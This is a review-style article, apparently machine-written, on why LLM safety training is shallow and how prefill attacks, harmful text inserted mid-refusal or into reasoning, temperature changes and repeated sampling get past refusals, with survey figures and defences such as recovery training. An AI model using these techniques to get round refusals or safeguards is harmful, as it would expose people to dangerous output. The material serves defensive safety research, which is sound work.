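# Robustness to prefilled responses and robustness to fine-tuning as separate goals of safety training

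## How safety-trained models refuse, and what an attacker can control

Prefill robustness and fine-tuning robustness are two properties that a language model trained to refuse harmful requests may have. A model with prefill robustness refuses or stops even when someone else has written a harmful opening for its answer, without changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A model with fine-tuning robustness stays safe after someone has trained those weights further, within a stated limit on data and training steps. Both properties matter most for models whose weights anyone can download, because a person with a copy can write the opening and can also retrain the model. Much of the research on both starts from the observation that ordinary safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few words of its answer. If that were the only problem, one fix might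 provide both properties.

### How a model produces a refusal

A language model works on tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. For a request $x$ and the part of the response that already exists, $y_{<t}$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. A sampling procedure then picks one token, appends it to the response and hands the longer text back to the model. The loop repeats until the procedure picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response of $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

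$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The computation treats $y_{<t}$ only as text, so the next-token distribution is the same whether the model generated those tokens or a person typed them in. No step in the loop determines at the start that the answer will be a refusal. The model generates "I cannot help with that" one token at a time, each likely given the ones before it.

A base model, which has only been trained to continue text from a very large collection, will comply with many harmful requests. Developers usually turn it into a safe assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the weights to lower $-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, which raises the probability of each token of the refusal given the tokens before it. In the second stage, they train the model on preferences between responses, where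 the preferred response to a harmful request is the refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's judgements of which responses are better, then trains the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the reward model and trains on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one.

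*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that this training redistributes probability among things the model can already do, so the model can still write harmful text but is less likely to. This is an inference from research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to change how often a model uses an ability more than which abilities it has. But it fits how easily attackers bring the behaviour back.

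Researchers measure how easily an attack succeeds by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which it obtains a response judged harmful. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) used a typical setup, with 330 harmful instructions across 11 kinds of misuse and the language model GPT-4 as the judge. They call the same share the harmfulness rate when there is no attack. Both rates depend on the test requests and the judge, so a difference of a few percentage points between papers means little.

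### Three points of control

Anyone who can talk to a model controls the request and can reword it. An attacker may also control the text of the response so far, the sampling procedure, or the weights.

An attacker who controls the response text can prefill it by placing text at the start of the model's response, which the model then continues as if it had written that text itself. An attacker who controls sampling can change settings such as temperature, which flattens or sharpens the distribution, and top-k and top-p, which exclude unlikely tokens. They can also draw many responses to one request and keep the most harmful. An attacker who controls the weights can edit them directly or train the model on harmful requests answered in full. Training on ordinary data can also weaken refusal, even if no one intends it to.

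| Who | Text of the response so far | Sampling | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Only indirectly, through the request | Can ask again | No |
| User of an API with prefill | Yes | Within the provider's limits | No |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | If the service offers prefill | Within the provider's limits | Indirectly, by choosing the training data |
| Weight-holder (anyone with a copy of the weights) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

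A chat user cannot type the first words of the model's answer but can make the model likely to produce a chosen opening. Qi and colleagues point out that a well-known family of attacks searches by computer for a string to append to the request, and that the search usually aims only to make an agreeable opening such as "Sure, here is" more probable.

Providers decide which of these controls to offer. Anthropic offered prefill for some years. Its developer guide *Prefill Claude’s response* recommended the feature for skipping preambles, forcing a format such as JSON and keeping a character consistent in role play. Prefill did not work with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic dropped prefill with Claude Opus 4.6. The 5 February 2026 entry in its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) states that the model "does not support prefilling assistant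 messages". Later Claude models don't support it either, even through Amazon's or Google's cloud, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a change note for a software framework that had relied on the feature.

Anthropic has also restricted control over sampling. On Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, and in August 2026 Anthropic dropped those settings from the main request methods of its Python library. Anthropic is withdrawing the settings model by model, and non-default values are still valid on Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to a late-2026 entry in its *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic gave no reason in the February entry for removing prefill, so calling the removal a safety measure would be a guess. The removal does prevent everyone who depends on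 Anthropic's servers from using the most direct way to control the response text.

Newer services add layers outside the model's own answer. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers cannot switch off thinking on that model, and the server checks whether anyone has altered the earlier conversation before it accepts a stored block of reasoning. Separate classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material, can also decline a request. A refusal from such a service may therefore come from a classifier, and such a refusal is not evidence of what the weights alone would produce.

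None of this applies to someone who has the model's weights, because they run the generation loop on their own machine, without the provider's filters. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) noted in the first version of their paper that attackers can readily control the decoding of open models. If a model's weights are public, any resistance to a prefill has to come from its training.

### Shallow alignment

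Evidence so far indicates that safety training provides less resistance to attack than a model's usual good behavior would suggest. Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when it changes the base model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. Attackers had exploited versions of this effect before it was named. Qi and colleagues offered shallow alignment as a common explanation for several attacks, but explicitly not for every weakness of safety training.

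The researchers first observed that refusals are highly stereotyped. On the 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model that Meta released in 2023, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. So the researchers took the base versions of both models, which had received no safety training, prefilled each answer with a few words of refusal, and let the model continue.

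| Opening written for the base model | Llama-2-7B base, harmful responses | Gemma-7B base, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |

When their responses were prefilled with "I apologize, but I cannot", the base models gave harmful responses almost as rarely as their safety-trained counterparts, which did so for 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) of the instructions without a prefill. People who write this seldom go on to do what they were asked, and a base model learns this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by making a few opening words likely, without changing how the model continues from them.

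This shows that a shortcut exists. To find out whether trained models take it, Qi and colleagues compared the two versions of each model token by token. They paired the 330 instructions with harmful answers, which they generated with a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and fed the same partial answer to the aligned and the base model. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two next-token distributions,

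$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)},$$

where $P$ is the aligned model's distribution, $Q$ the base model's, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as $P$ puts weight on tokens that $Q$ makes unlikely. For both the Llama and the Gemma pair it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. A few words into a harmful answer, the aligned model was predicting much as the base model did. A prefill exploits exactly this, by starting the model beyond the region that safety training changed.

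These early results come from small models, but later work has found the same pattern. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones on Llama 3.1 8B. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the shallowness of current alignment as known, and presents a design in which the model assesses the request before committing to a response. Training with this design spreads the divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions over the whole assessment, with a peak near the decision. The concentration of the divergence in the opening words therefore depends on how developers structure the training and the response.

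Even "shallow" safety training changes the probabilities of later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less probable an aligned model makes each token of an unsafe response than an unaligned model does, as a difference of logarithms. Between positions 20 and 100, the baseline models averaged 3.3, which is a factor of about 27 per token (as a geometric mean) if the logarithms are natural. A new training schedule raised the average to 9.0, so the baselines left considerable room for improvement. This measure needs only the probability that each model gives to the token that actually comes next, whereas KL divergence needs both full distributions. Both measures require running the aligned model and its unaligned counterpart, which outsiders can generally do only when the weights of both are open. Only the developers of the leading closed models can check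 in this way how shallow those models' safety training is.

### Why training ends up there

The training data partly explains this. Qi and colleagues observe that people who write example refusals refuse from the first word, because it would be unnatural to start giving harmful instructions and then stop. Supervised training therefore contains almost no examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In RLHF, the reward applies to responses the model itself generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would do after one.

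A written refusal may run to hundreds of tokens, and supervised training covers all of them, yet the later tokens contribute little. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this by autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to continue whatever kind of response is under way. They idealise this as the assumption that, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above $1 - \epsilon$. The assumption applies to both refusals and harmful answers.

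Training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the model gives low probability. The model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. When training raises the log-probability of a target token that currently has probability $p$, the push on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. If the base model gives "I" a probability of 0.01 as the first token after a harmful request, $1 - p$ is 0.99. If, a few tokens into the refusal, the base model already gives the next word a probability of 0.99, $1 - p$ is only 0.01, so training on the example changes that prediction very little.

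Lyu and colleagues turn this into a bound. If $C$ limits how strongly the scores respond to the weights, the gradient of the next-token distribution at any position after $t_c$ is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, and the late contributions to the training gradient shrink accordingly, for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. This is more surprising for DPO, which trains on harmful answers as rejected responses, but the bound holds there too because the late tokens of a harmful answer are as predictable from its beginning as those of a refusal. They then extend the result to many steps. If the steps are small enough, each update barely changes the late distributions, so the assumption still roughly holds for the next one.

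To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with one refusal and one harmful response, and measured the probabilities that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave to the actual next token. These rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off around 0.5. Lyu and colleagues read this as support for a weaker version of their assumption, because 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That is fair, but with $\epsilon = 0.5$ the theorem's bound becomes $C$, which is too loose to separate late positions from early ones. The argument gives a good reason to expect the gradient to be weighted towards the opening tokens, but it does not establish how heavily.

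Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by analysing the reward instead of the text. Young considers an objective that lowers the expected harm of the model's responses while penalising divergence from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that position $t$'s contribution to the gradient of expected harm is the covariance, across the possible next tokens, between $h_t$ and $\nabla_\theta \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, averaged over the openings that the model itself produces. The covariance is zero where every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same. After "I apologize, but I cannot", nearly any continuation is harmless, so the choice of next token provides almost no training signal. Young calls the last position at which harm is still undecided the harm horizon, and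 the gradient is zero beyond it. The averaging also makes Qi and colleagues' remark about RLHF precise, because a harmful opening that the model hardly ever produces has hardly any weight in the average.

On this account, more data or longer training with the same objective would not help, because a shallow solution is the best one available. The result is purely theoretical and treats harm as a fixed, known function of the text, whereas real training relies on a fallible reward model. Young also shows in an appendix that because a transformer, the standard design for language models, uses the same weights at every position, an update made for the first tokens also affects predictions of later ones. The distributions late in a response can then differ from the base model's for reasons unrelated to harm, so a raised KL divergence there is weak evidence of deep alignment. A more direct test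 is to measure how likely the model is to return to refusing after harmful text.

Bach and colleagues offer a rival explanation based on token position itself. They argue that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and influence every later prediction, so the weights that govern them receive strong and repeated corrections, while the signal for later tokens is diluted as it passes through the model's attention computations. They propose to track this by the size of the gradient of $\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ at each position. That quantity would also fall if later tokens were merely easier to predict, so a decline would be consistent with both explanations.

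The accounts do differ on how much a model should learn from a late token that is hard to predict. It should learn little if position weakens the training signal, but as much as from an early token if predictability is what weakens it. Recovery training uses responses that begin harmfully and then turn to refusal, which places a very unlikely token deep inside the answer. This training markedly changes what models do at that point, which favours predictability as the main cause, though position may also weaken the signal somewhat.

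## What robustness to prefilled responses means

Nobody can test every harmful opening an attacker might write, so any claim of prefill robustness is limited to a particular set of openings, up to some length, on a particular set of requests.

### A formal definition

Let $X$ be a set of harmful requests, and for each request $x$ let $H(x)$ be a set of harmful texts that an attacker might place in the response. Write $h_{\le k}$ for the first $k$ tokens of such a text. Let $c$ be anything that stands in the response before the harmful text begins, chosen from a set $C(x)$. In an ordinary prefill $c$ is empty. The model then generates a continuation $y$, and a judge, usually another language model, gives $J(x,y)=1$ if the continuation is harmful. A model with fixed weights $\theta$ is robust to these prefills, up to length $K$ and with threshold $\delta$, if

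$$\Pr_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, c,\, h_{\le k})}\big[J(x,y)=1\big] \le \delta$$

for every $x \in X$, $c \in C(x)$, $h \in H(x)$ and $0 \le k \le K$. With $c$ empty and $k=0$, the attacker has written nothing and the condition is just that the model refuses harmful requests in normal use.

The word "every" makes this standard much stricter than the averages most papers report. If a model always continues harmfully after one of a hundred openings and never after the others, its average attack success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries all hundred will succeed.

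Measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of $H$. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) compared 23 kinds of opening on six large recent models. On average, a stock phrase of agreement led to harmful responses to 19.6% of requests, while the most effective kind of opening did so for 73.7%. A developer who tested only the stock phrase would greatly overestimate how safe these models are.

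A model may also learn to refuse after the particular phrases in its training data but not after others. *INSEP* (2026), a defence that includes training against prefills, guards against this by using different agreeable openers for training and evaluation. At every training step, each harmful request gets a new opener drawn at random from a pool of 86. The evaluation tests whether the refusals carry over to new wording, but not what the model would do after several paragraphs of harmful text.

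The length of a prefill matters too. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), researchers tried to restore refusal after a prefill by adding a direction associated with harm to the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing text. At a fixed strength, this worked 86% of the time after the prefill "Sure," but only 6–12% of the time after a longer opening that promised a detailed guide. The longer opening also commits the model more firmly to answering, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from length alone.

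The set $C$ covers different positions for the harmful text. An attacker can write a refusal first and put the harmful text after it. With a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, the attacker can put the harmful text in the reasoning or in the answer. A model may resist harmful text in one position but not in another.

### How open models do now

The survey by Struppek and colleagues covers 50 models from six providers, far more than earlier studies of prefilling. Its main test uses 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, the researchers prepared five versions of each of the 23 kinds of opening, 115 prefills in all. They counted an attack on a request as successful if any of these prefills produced a harmful response. For comparison, they put each request to the model 115 times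 without a prefill, giving the attacker the same number of tries.

This success rate is close to a direct test of the definition above, because the model fails on a request if even one opening works. The scoring is also strict, since a response counted only if one judge model rated it as strong, actionable help and a second labelled it harmful. Both judges read the request and the continuation, without the prefill.

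The table gives results for some of the larger models. The "best single kind" is the kind of opening that succeeded on the most requests, with five tries per request.

| Model | Where the prefill stood | Best single kind | Any of 115 prefills | No prefill, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Reasoning | 17.3% | 25.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Answer, reasoning left empty | 90.5% | 100% | 29.6% |
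| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | Reasoning | 32.4% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking 235B | Reasoning | 43.0% | 84.4% | 1.7% |
| GLM-4.7 355B | Reasoning | 73.7% | 96.1% | 16.2% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Reasoning | 91.6% | 100% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 671B (0528) | Reasoning | 96.1% | 99.4% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | Answer | 87.7% | 96.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | Answer | 87.2% | 97.2% | 7.3% |
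| Llama 4 Maverick | Answer | 88.3% | 96.6% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | Answer | 91.1% | 97.2% | 67.0% |

Good behaviour without a prefill is very weak evidence of good behaviour with one. Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B gave a harmful response to only one of 179 requests when the researchers made each request 115 times without a prefill, but to 96.6% of them with prefills. Larger models were not more robust to prefills. The instruction-trained Llama 3 models gave harmful responses to 96.6% of requests at 1 billion parameters and 97.2% at 405 billion. Among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models, the rate rose with size, from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion.

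GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had the lowest failure rate of the large models, but only when the prefill was in its reasoning. In that case, the model usually explained briefly why the request was not allowed, then refused. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and put the prefill in the answer, the model failed on all 179 requests. Even without a prefill, leaving out the reasoning raised the failure rate over 115 tries from 0.6% to 29.6%. Much of this model's safety therefore seems to depend on reasoning about the request, which anyone with the weights can prevent.

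Resistance to prefills inside the reasoning also depended on which openings were tried. Struppek and colleagues wrote an opening tailored to GPT-OSS-120B, without much effort to optimise it, and it succeeded on 92.2% of requests. Of the six large recent models the survey highlights, Qwen3-Next Thinking is the most resistant when an attacker can choose where to place the prefill, but attacks still succeeded on 75.4% of requests. A single tailored kind of opening also worked better on this model, succeeding on 54.8% of requests compared with 32.4% for the best general kind. Its success rate was 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

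When attacked in their reasoning, most of the other reasoning models wrote the harmful material there and then often refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks. That is right for open models, because anyone who has the weights can read the reasoning. The same behaviour would expose much less in a service that shows only the final answer.

The measured success rates depend heavily on the judges. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the rate is 95.5% according to one judge and 100% according to the other, but 75.4% when both had to agree about the same response. For GPT-OSS-120B with the prefill in its reasoning, the corresponding rates are 40.2%, 84.4% and 25.1%. GPT-OSS-120B is more resistant by all three measures, but how well it resists depends partly on what counts as harmful. The researchers also did not check whether the harmful answers were correct,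 and most of the requests were fairly general questions, so the survey is weaker evidence about specialised technical help.

Some researchers isolate the effect of the attack by subtracting the probability that the model complies without a prefill from the probability that it complies with one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) defines its prefill attack rate this way. The difference is useful for studying how prefills work, but it can make an unsafe model look robust. In the survey, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful responses to 93.3% of requests over 115 tries without a prefill and to 98.3% with prefills. The difference is only 5 percentage points because the rate was already high without a prefill.

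Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with refusal-direction removal, which deletes from a model's weights the direction most associated with refusal. Over five tries per request, the altered models gave harmful responses to 78.2% of requests for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. The full set of prefills achieved similar rates on the original models, but response quality differed. A judge model rated the altered model's response better in 92.2% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Thinking, but rated the prefilled response better in 86.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. So for some models, someone with access to the weights can elicit harmful responses about as effectively by prefilling as by changing the weights.

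### Recovery training

The most direct way to make a model robust to prefills is to train it on them. Qi and colleagues start from the way the probability of a harmful answer $h$ splits into two factors:

$$p_\theta(h \mid x) = p_\theta(h_1 \mid x)\; p_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making its first token $h_1$ impossible, even if the rest of the answer remains certain once $h_1$ is in place. The model then never gives the answer on its own, but gives it whenever an attacker supplies $h_1$. Recovery training lowers the probability that the model continues the answer after $h_1$ or a longer opening.

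The training data consists of triplets $(x, h, r)$, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. For each example the procedure first draws a length $k$. Half the time $k$ is 0, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100, all equally likely. The procedure then places the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer after the request and trains the model to continue with the refusal, using the loss

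$$-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

The loss covers only the refusal tokens, so the model does not learn to write the harmful tokens, which serve only as context. The examples with $k=0$ are ordinary refusals and keep the model refusing from the first word. In the others, the response may break off in the middle of an instruction and turn to "I cannot fulfill your request". Ordinary safety data contains almost no such responses, so a refusal at that point is initially very unlikely, and training on these examples has a strong effect.

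A model trained only on refusals could start to refuse harmless requests, or become worse at answering them. Qi and colleagues therefore add a benign anchor. They take harmless instructions from a public collection called Alpaca, record how the model answered them before recovery training, and train it to keep giving those answers. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big],$$

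where $x'$ is a harmless instruction, $y'$ is the model's earlier answer, and $\alpha = 0.2$. They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 triplets. Meta had already given the model its safety training, and because that process is not public, the researchers could not build recovery examples into it from the start.

They then prefilled the model's answers to their 330 harmful instructions with the first tokens of harmful answers. The attacks succeeded far less often at every prefill length they tested.

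| Harmful tokens in the prefill | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the base model also became much larger at later tokens of harmful answers, so the training affected the part of the response that ordinary safety training had barely changed. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

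The training also gave some protection against attacks that don't prefill the response. An attack that appends an optimised string to the request succeeded 18.4% of the time on the same instructions, down from 36.5%, and 19.0% of the time on another set, down from 65.6%. Attacks that alter how the response is sampled also succeeded less often. These are early results on a small model, and the prefills were at most 40 tokens long, well within the range covered in training.

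Training without prefills can also provide some prefill robustness. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a defence against attacks made through the request and also tests it on prefills. When responses were prefilled with the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable response, the defence reduced average attack success across models from 49.6% to 21.7%. For Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, attack success stayed at or below 5.5% and did not rise with longer prefills. The defence worked less well on others, which raised the average, and the paper concludes that some models may still need training on prefills.

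*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) reports a similar tendency for a method that trains a model to take on a safe role instead of only imitating refusals. On three sets of harmful requests, prefills raised attack success less for most models trained this way than for models with ordinary supervised safety training. A smaller rise is an improvement, but the final attack success rate could still be high.

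### Prefills longer than the training examples

Recovery training covers prefills only up to a chosen length, and an attacker can use a longer one. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. Strong models rarely write harmful answers that long, so the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write harmful answers, which averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They cut these answers off at various lengths, let each tested model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for standard refusal phrases.

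One model was a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to recover from openings of up to about a hundred tokens. The table shows how often it refused after 500 harmful tokens, on four sets of requests.

| Requests | Gemma-2-9B | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

At $K = 500$, the original model almost never refused, while the recovery-trained model refused in roughly half of the cases. The training clearly generalised beyond the lengths it covered, but not enough to meet any useful threshold at this length. These figures are not directly comparable with attack success rates, because a model would count as not refusing if it drifted into harmless text without a standard phrase of refusal, or if it stopped after 60 tokens.

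Lyu and colleagues used a simpler form of recovery training, in which every harmful opening was 50 tokens long, and tested it with prefills of 25 to 100 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success was 1.3% with prefills of 25 tokens and 4.2% with 50, then jumped to 20.6% with 75 and 29.0% with 100. Llama-2-7B-Chat showed a steadier rise, from 3.8% at 25 tokens to 20.9% at 100. Protection weakened soon after the prefill exceeded the training length, although mixing lengths, as Qi and colleagues did, might make the decline more gradual.

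Zhang and colleagues describe an arms race in which training on longer openings moves the point of failure further into the response, and the attacker then uses a longer prefill. They suggest that ordinary instruction-following training, which rewards smooth continuation, conflicts with recovery training, which rewards an abrupt stop. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not vary the length of the training examples, so they do not show how far into a response longer examples could extend the protection or what drawbacks they would have.

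A model can recognise that a response is harmful and still fail to stop. Zhang and colleagues interrupted the original Gemma-2-9B after 500 harmful tokens by inserting the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. Without any further training, the model then refused in 79.2% to 93.6% of cases, depending on the set of requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations at those markers, identified at least 99.7% of the harmful responses. The model therefore had the information it needed to refuse, but did not use it during ordinary generation.

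Such checks can protect a service whose operator controls the generation loop. They do not make the model itself robust under the definition above, because they add text or a classifier from outside the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who runs an open model can remove them.

The same researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model from 2025 that accepted prefills through its API. It refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a prefill of 100 harmful tokens, and the rate fell to between about 0% and 15% with longer prefills. When the researchers appended an extra assistant message as a substitute for the inserted markers, the refusal rate rose back to 90% or more.

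Recent evidence about closed models comes mainly from their developers, since outsiders can no longer prefill the newer Claude models through the API. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to prefills. A new model can therefore improve on most measures of safety and still become easier to attack in this way, so prefill robustness is worth measuring separately even when customers can't use prefills.

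### Harmful text later in a response

Recovery training also assumes that the harmful text comes first. Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when it comes later. They cut off an ordinary refusal at a random position, added a short piece of a harmful answer, and let the model continue. In the notation above, $c$ is now the first part of a refusal. An ordinary prefill is the special case in which the cut comes before the first word.

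The refusal did little to protect the model. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, the attack succeeded more than 75% of the time, and even 10 harmful tokens could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues attribute this, too, to autoregressive consistency. On this view, a few harmful tokens just before the point where the model starts writing can outweigh a much longer refusal before them.

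They then compared three ways of training Llama-2-7B-Chat further. The first used ordinary refusals. The second was their version of recovery training, with 50 harmful tokens at the start of each response. The third, insertion training, used the same number of harmful tokens but placed them inside a refusal. For each example it tried 32 random positions and chose the one where the current model was most inclined to continue harmfully. It measured this inclination for a partial response $\tau$ as

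$$\Phi_\theta(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log p_\theta(h_{q+1:q+T} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{r \in R} \frac{1}{|r|}\log p_\theta(r \mid \tau),$$

where $q$ is the number of harmful tokens already inserted, $T$ is the number of further harmful tokens scored, and $R$ is a small collection of possible refusals. The score is high if the next part of the harmful answer is likely and even the most likely refusal is improbable. The model then learned to return to its refusal from the position with the highest score. As in Qi and colleagues' method, all three versions also trained on harmless examples to preserve the model's usefulness.

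| Training | Inserted text, 25 tokens | Inserted text, 100 tokens | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery training | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Insertion training | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Recovery training still helped when the harmful text came later in the response, cutting attack success from 76.6% to 18.4% for 25 harmful tokens. But 18.4% was almost five times the rate for a prefill of the same length. An attacker would do better against this model by writing part of a refusal before the harmful text, though this would have made almost no difference against the model trained only on ordinary refusals. A test that puts harmful text only at the beginning would miss this weakness.

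Insertion training closed most of the gap on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but it did not always protect better than recovery training. On Gemma-2-9B, 25 inserted tokens succeeded less often after insertion training than after recovery training (0.3% vs. 13.2%), but 25-token prefills succeeded more often (13.8% vs. 7.1%), as did 100-token prefills (29.2% vs. 22.6%). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 100-token prefills succeeded less often after insertion training (23.1% vs. 29.0%).

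The comparison is somewhat unfair to recovery training, which used one fixed length at one fixed position, while the insertion method searched for the hardest position in each example. Recovery training with varied positions and lengths might do better on both tests. Still, the results on Gemma show that protection at one place in the response may not extend to another, so a developer has to train and test the model with prefills at both places.

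## Decoding manipulation and repeated sampling

A prefill gets a model past its refusal by supplying the opening of its response. Sampling sometimes produces such an opening by chance, when it selects an unlikely first word and the model continues from there. An attacker can exploit this without changing the weights or writing any of the response. They can raise the temperature, loosen the truncation, pick lower-ranked tokens at each step, use a second, retrained model to steer the sampling, or draw many responses and keep the most harmful. Someone who has the weights can do all of these, and an API customer who cannot change the settings can still send the same request many times.

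### What the settings do

If $z_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, sampling at temperature $T$ picks that token with probability

$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}.$$

At $T=1$ the sampler uses the model's own distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 98% and one other token has the remaining 2%. The odds are 49 to 1 at $T=1$ and 7 to 1 at $T=2$, so the chance of sampling the other token rises from 2% to 12.5%. If 20 tokens share the 2% equally, the chance of sampling one of them rises to 39%. Many of those tokens lead to nonsense, which limits how far an attacker can usefully raise the temperature.

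Truncation usually makes refusal more likely. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value. If a refusal token has a probability of 98%, a top-p of 0.9 excludes every other token. Qi and colleagues ran their ordinary safety tests at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, so wherever one refusal token had more than 60% of the probability, the model had to produce it. Such settings can make a model look much safer than it would be without truncation.

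### Leaving the refusal, then answering

For a given request and fixed settings, let $q$ be the probability that a sampled response leaves the refusal opening, and $r$ the probability that a harmful answer follows once it has. Each sample is then harmful with probability

$$p = q \times r.$$

This leaves out responses that open with a refusal and turn harmful later. Such responses seem to be rare without interference, because the safety-trained Llama and Gemma models gave no harmful responses after any of the five refusal openings that Qi and colleagues tried.

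Ordinary refusal training lowers $q$ and recovery training lowers $r$. A prefill sets $q$ to 1, so a model that relied on a low $q$ has no protection left. If the attacker draws $N$ independent samples, at least one is harmful with probability

$$1-(1-qr)^N.$$

In the table, $q$ is 0.02, chosen for illustration, and $r$ falls from 0.5 to 0.03. The two values of $r$ are close to the success rates Qi and colleagues measured with 10-token prefills before and after recovery training.

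| Attack | $q$ | $r$ | 1 sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, ordinary refusal training | 0.02 | 0.5 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Sampling, after recovery training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06% | 6% | 45% |
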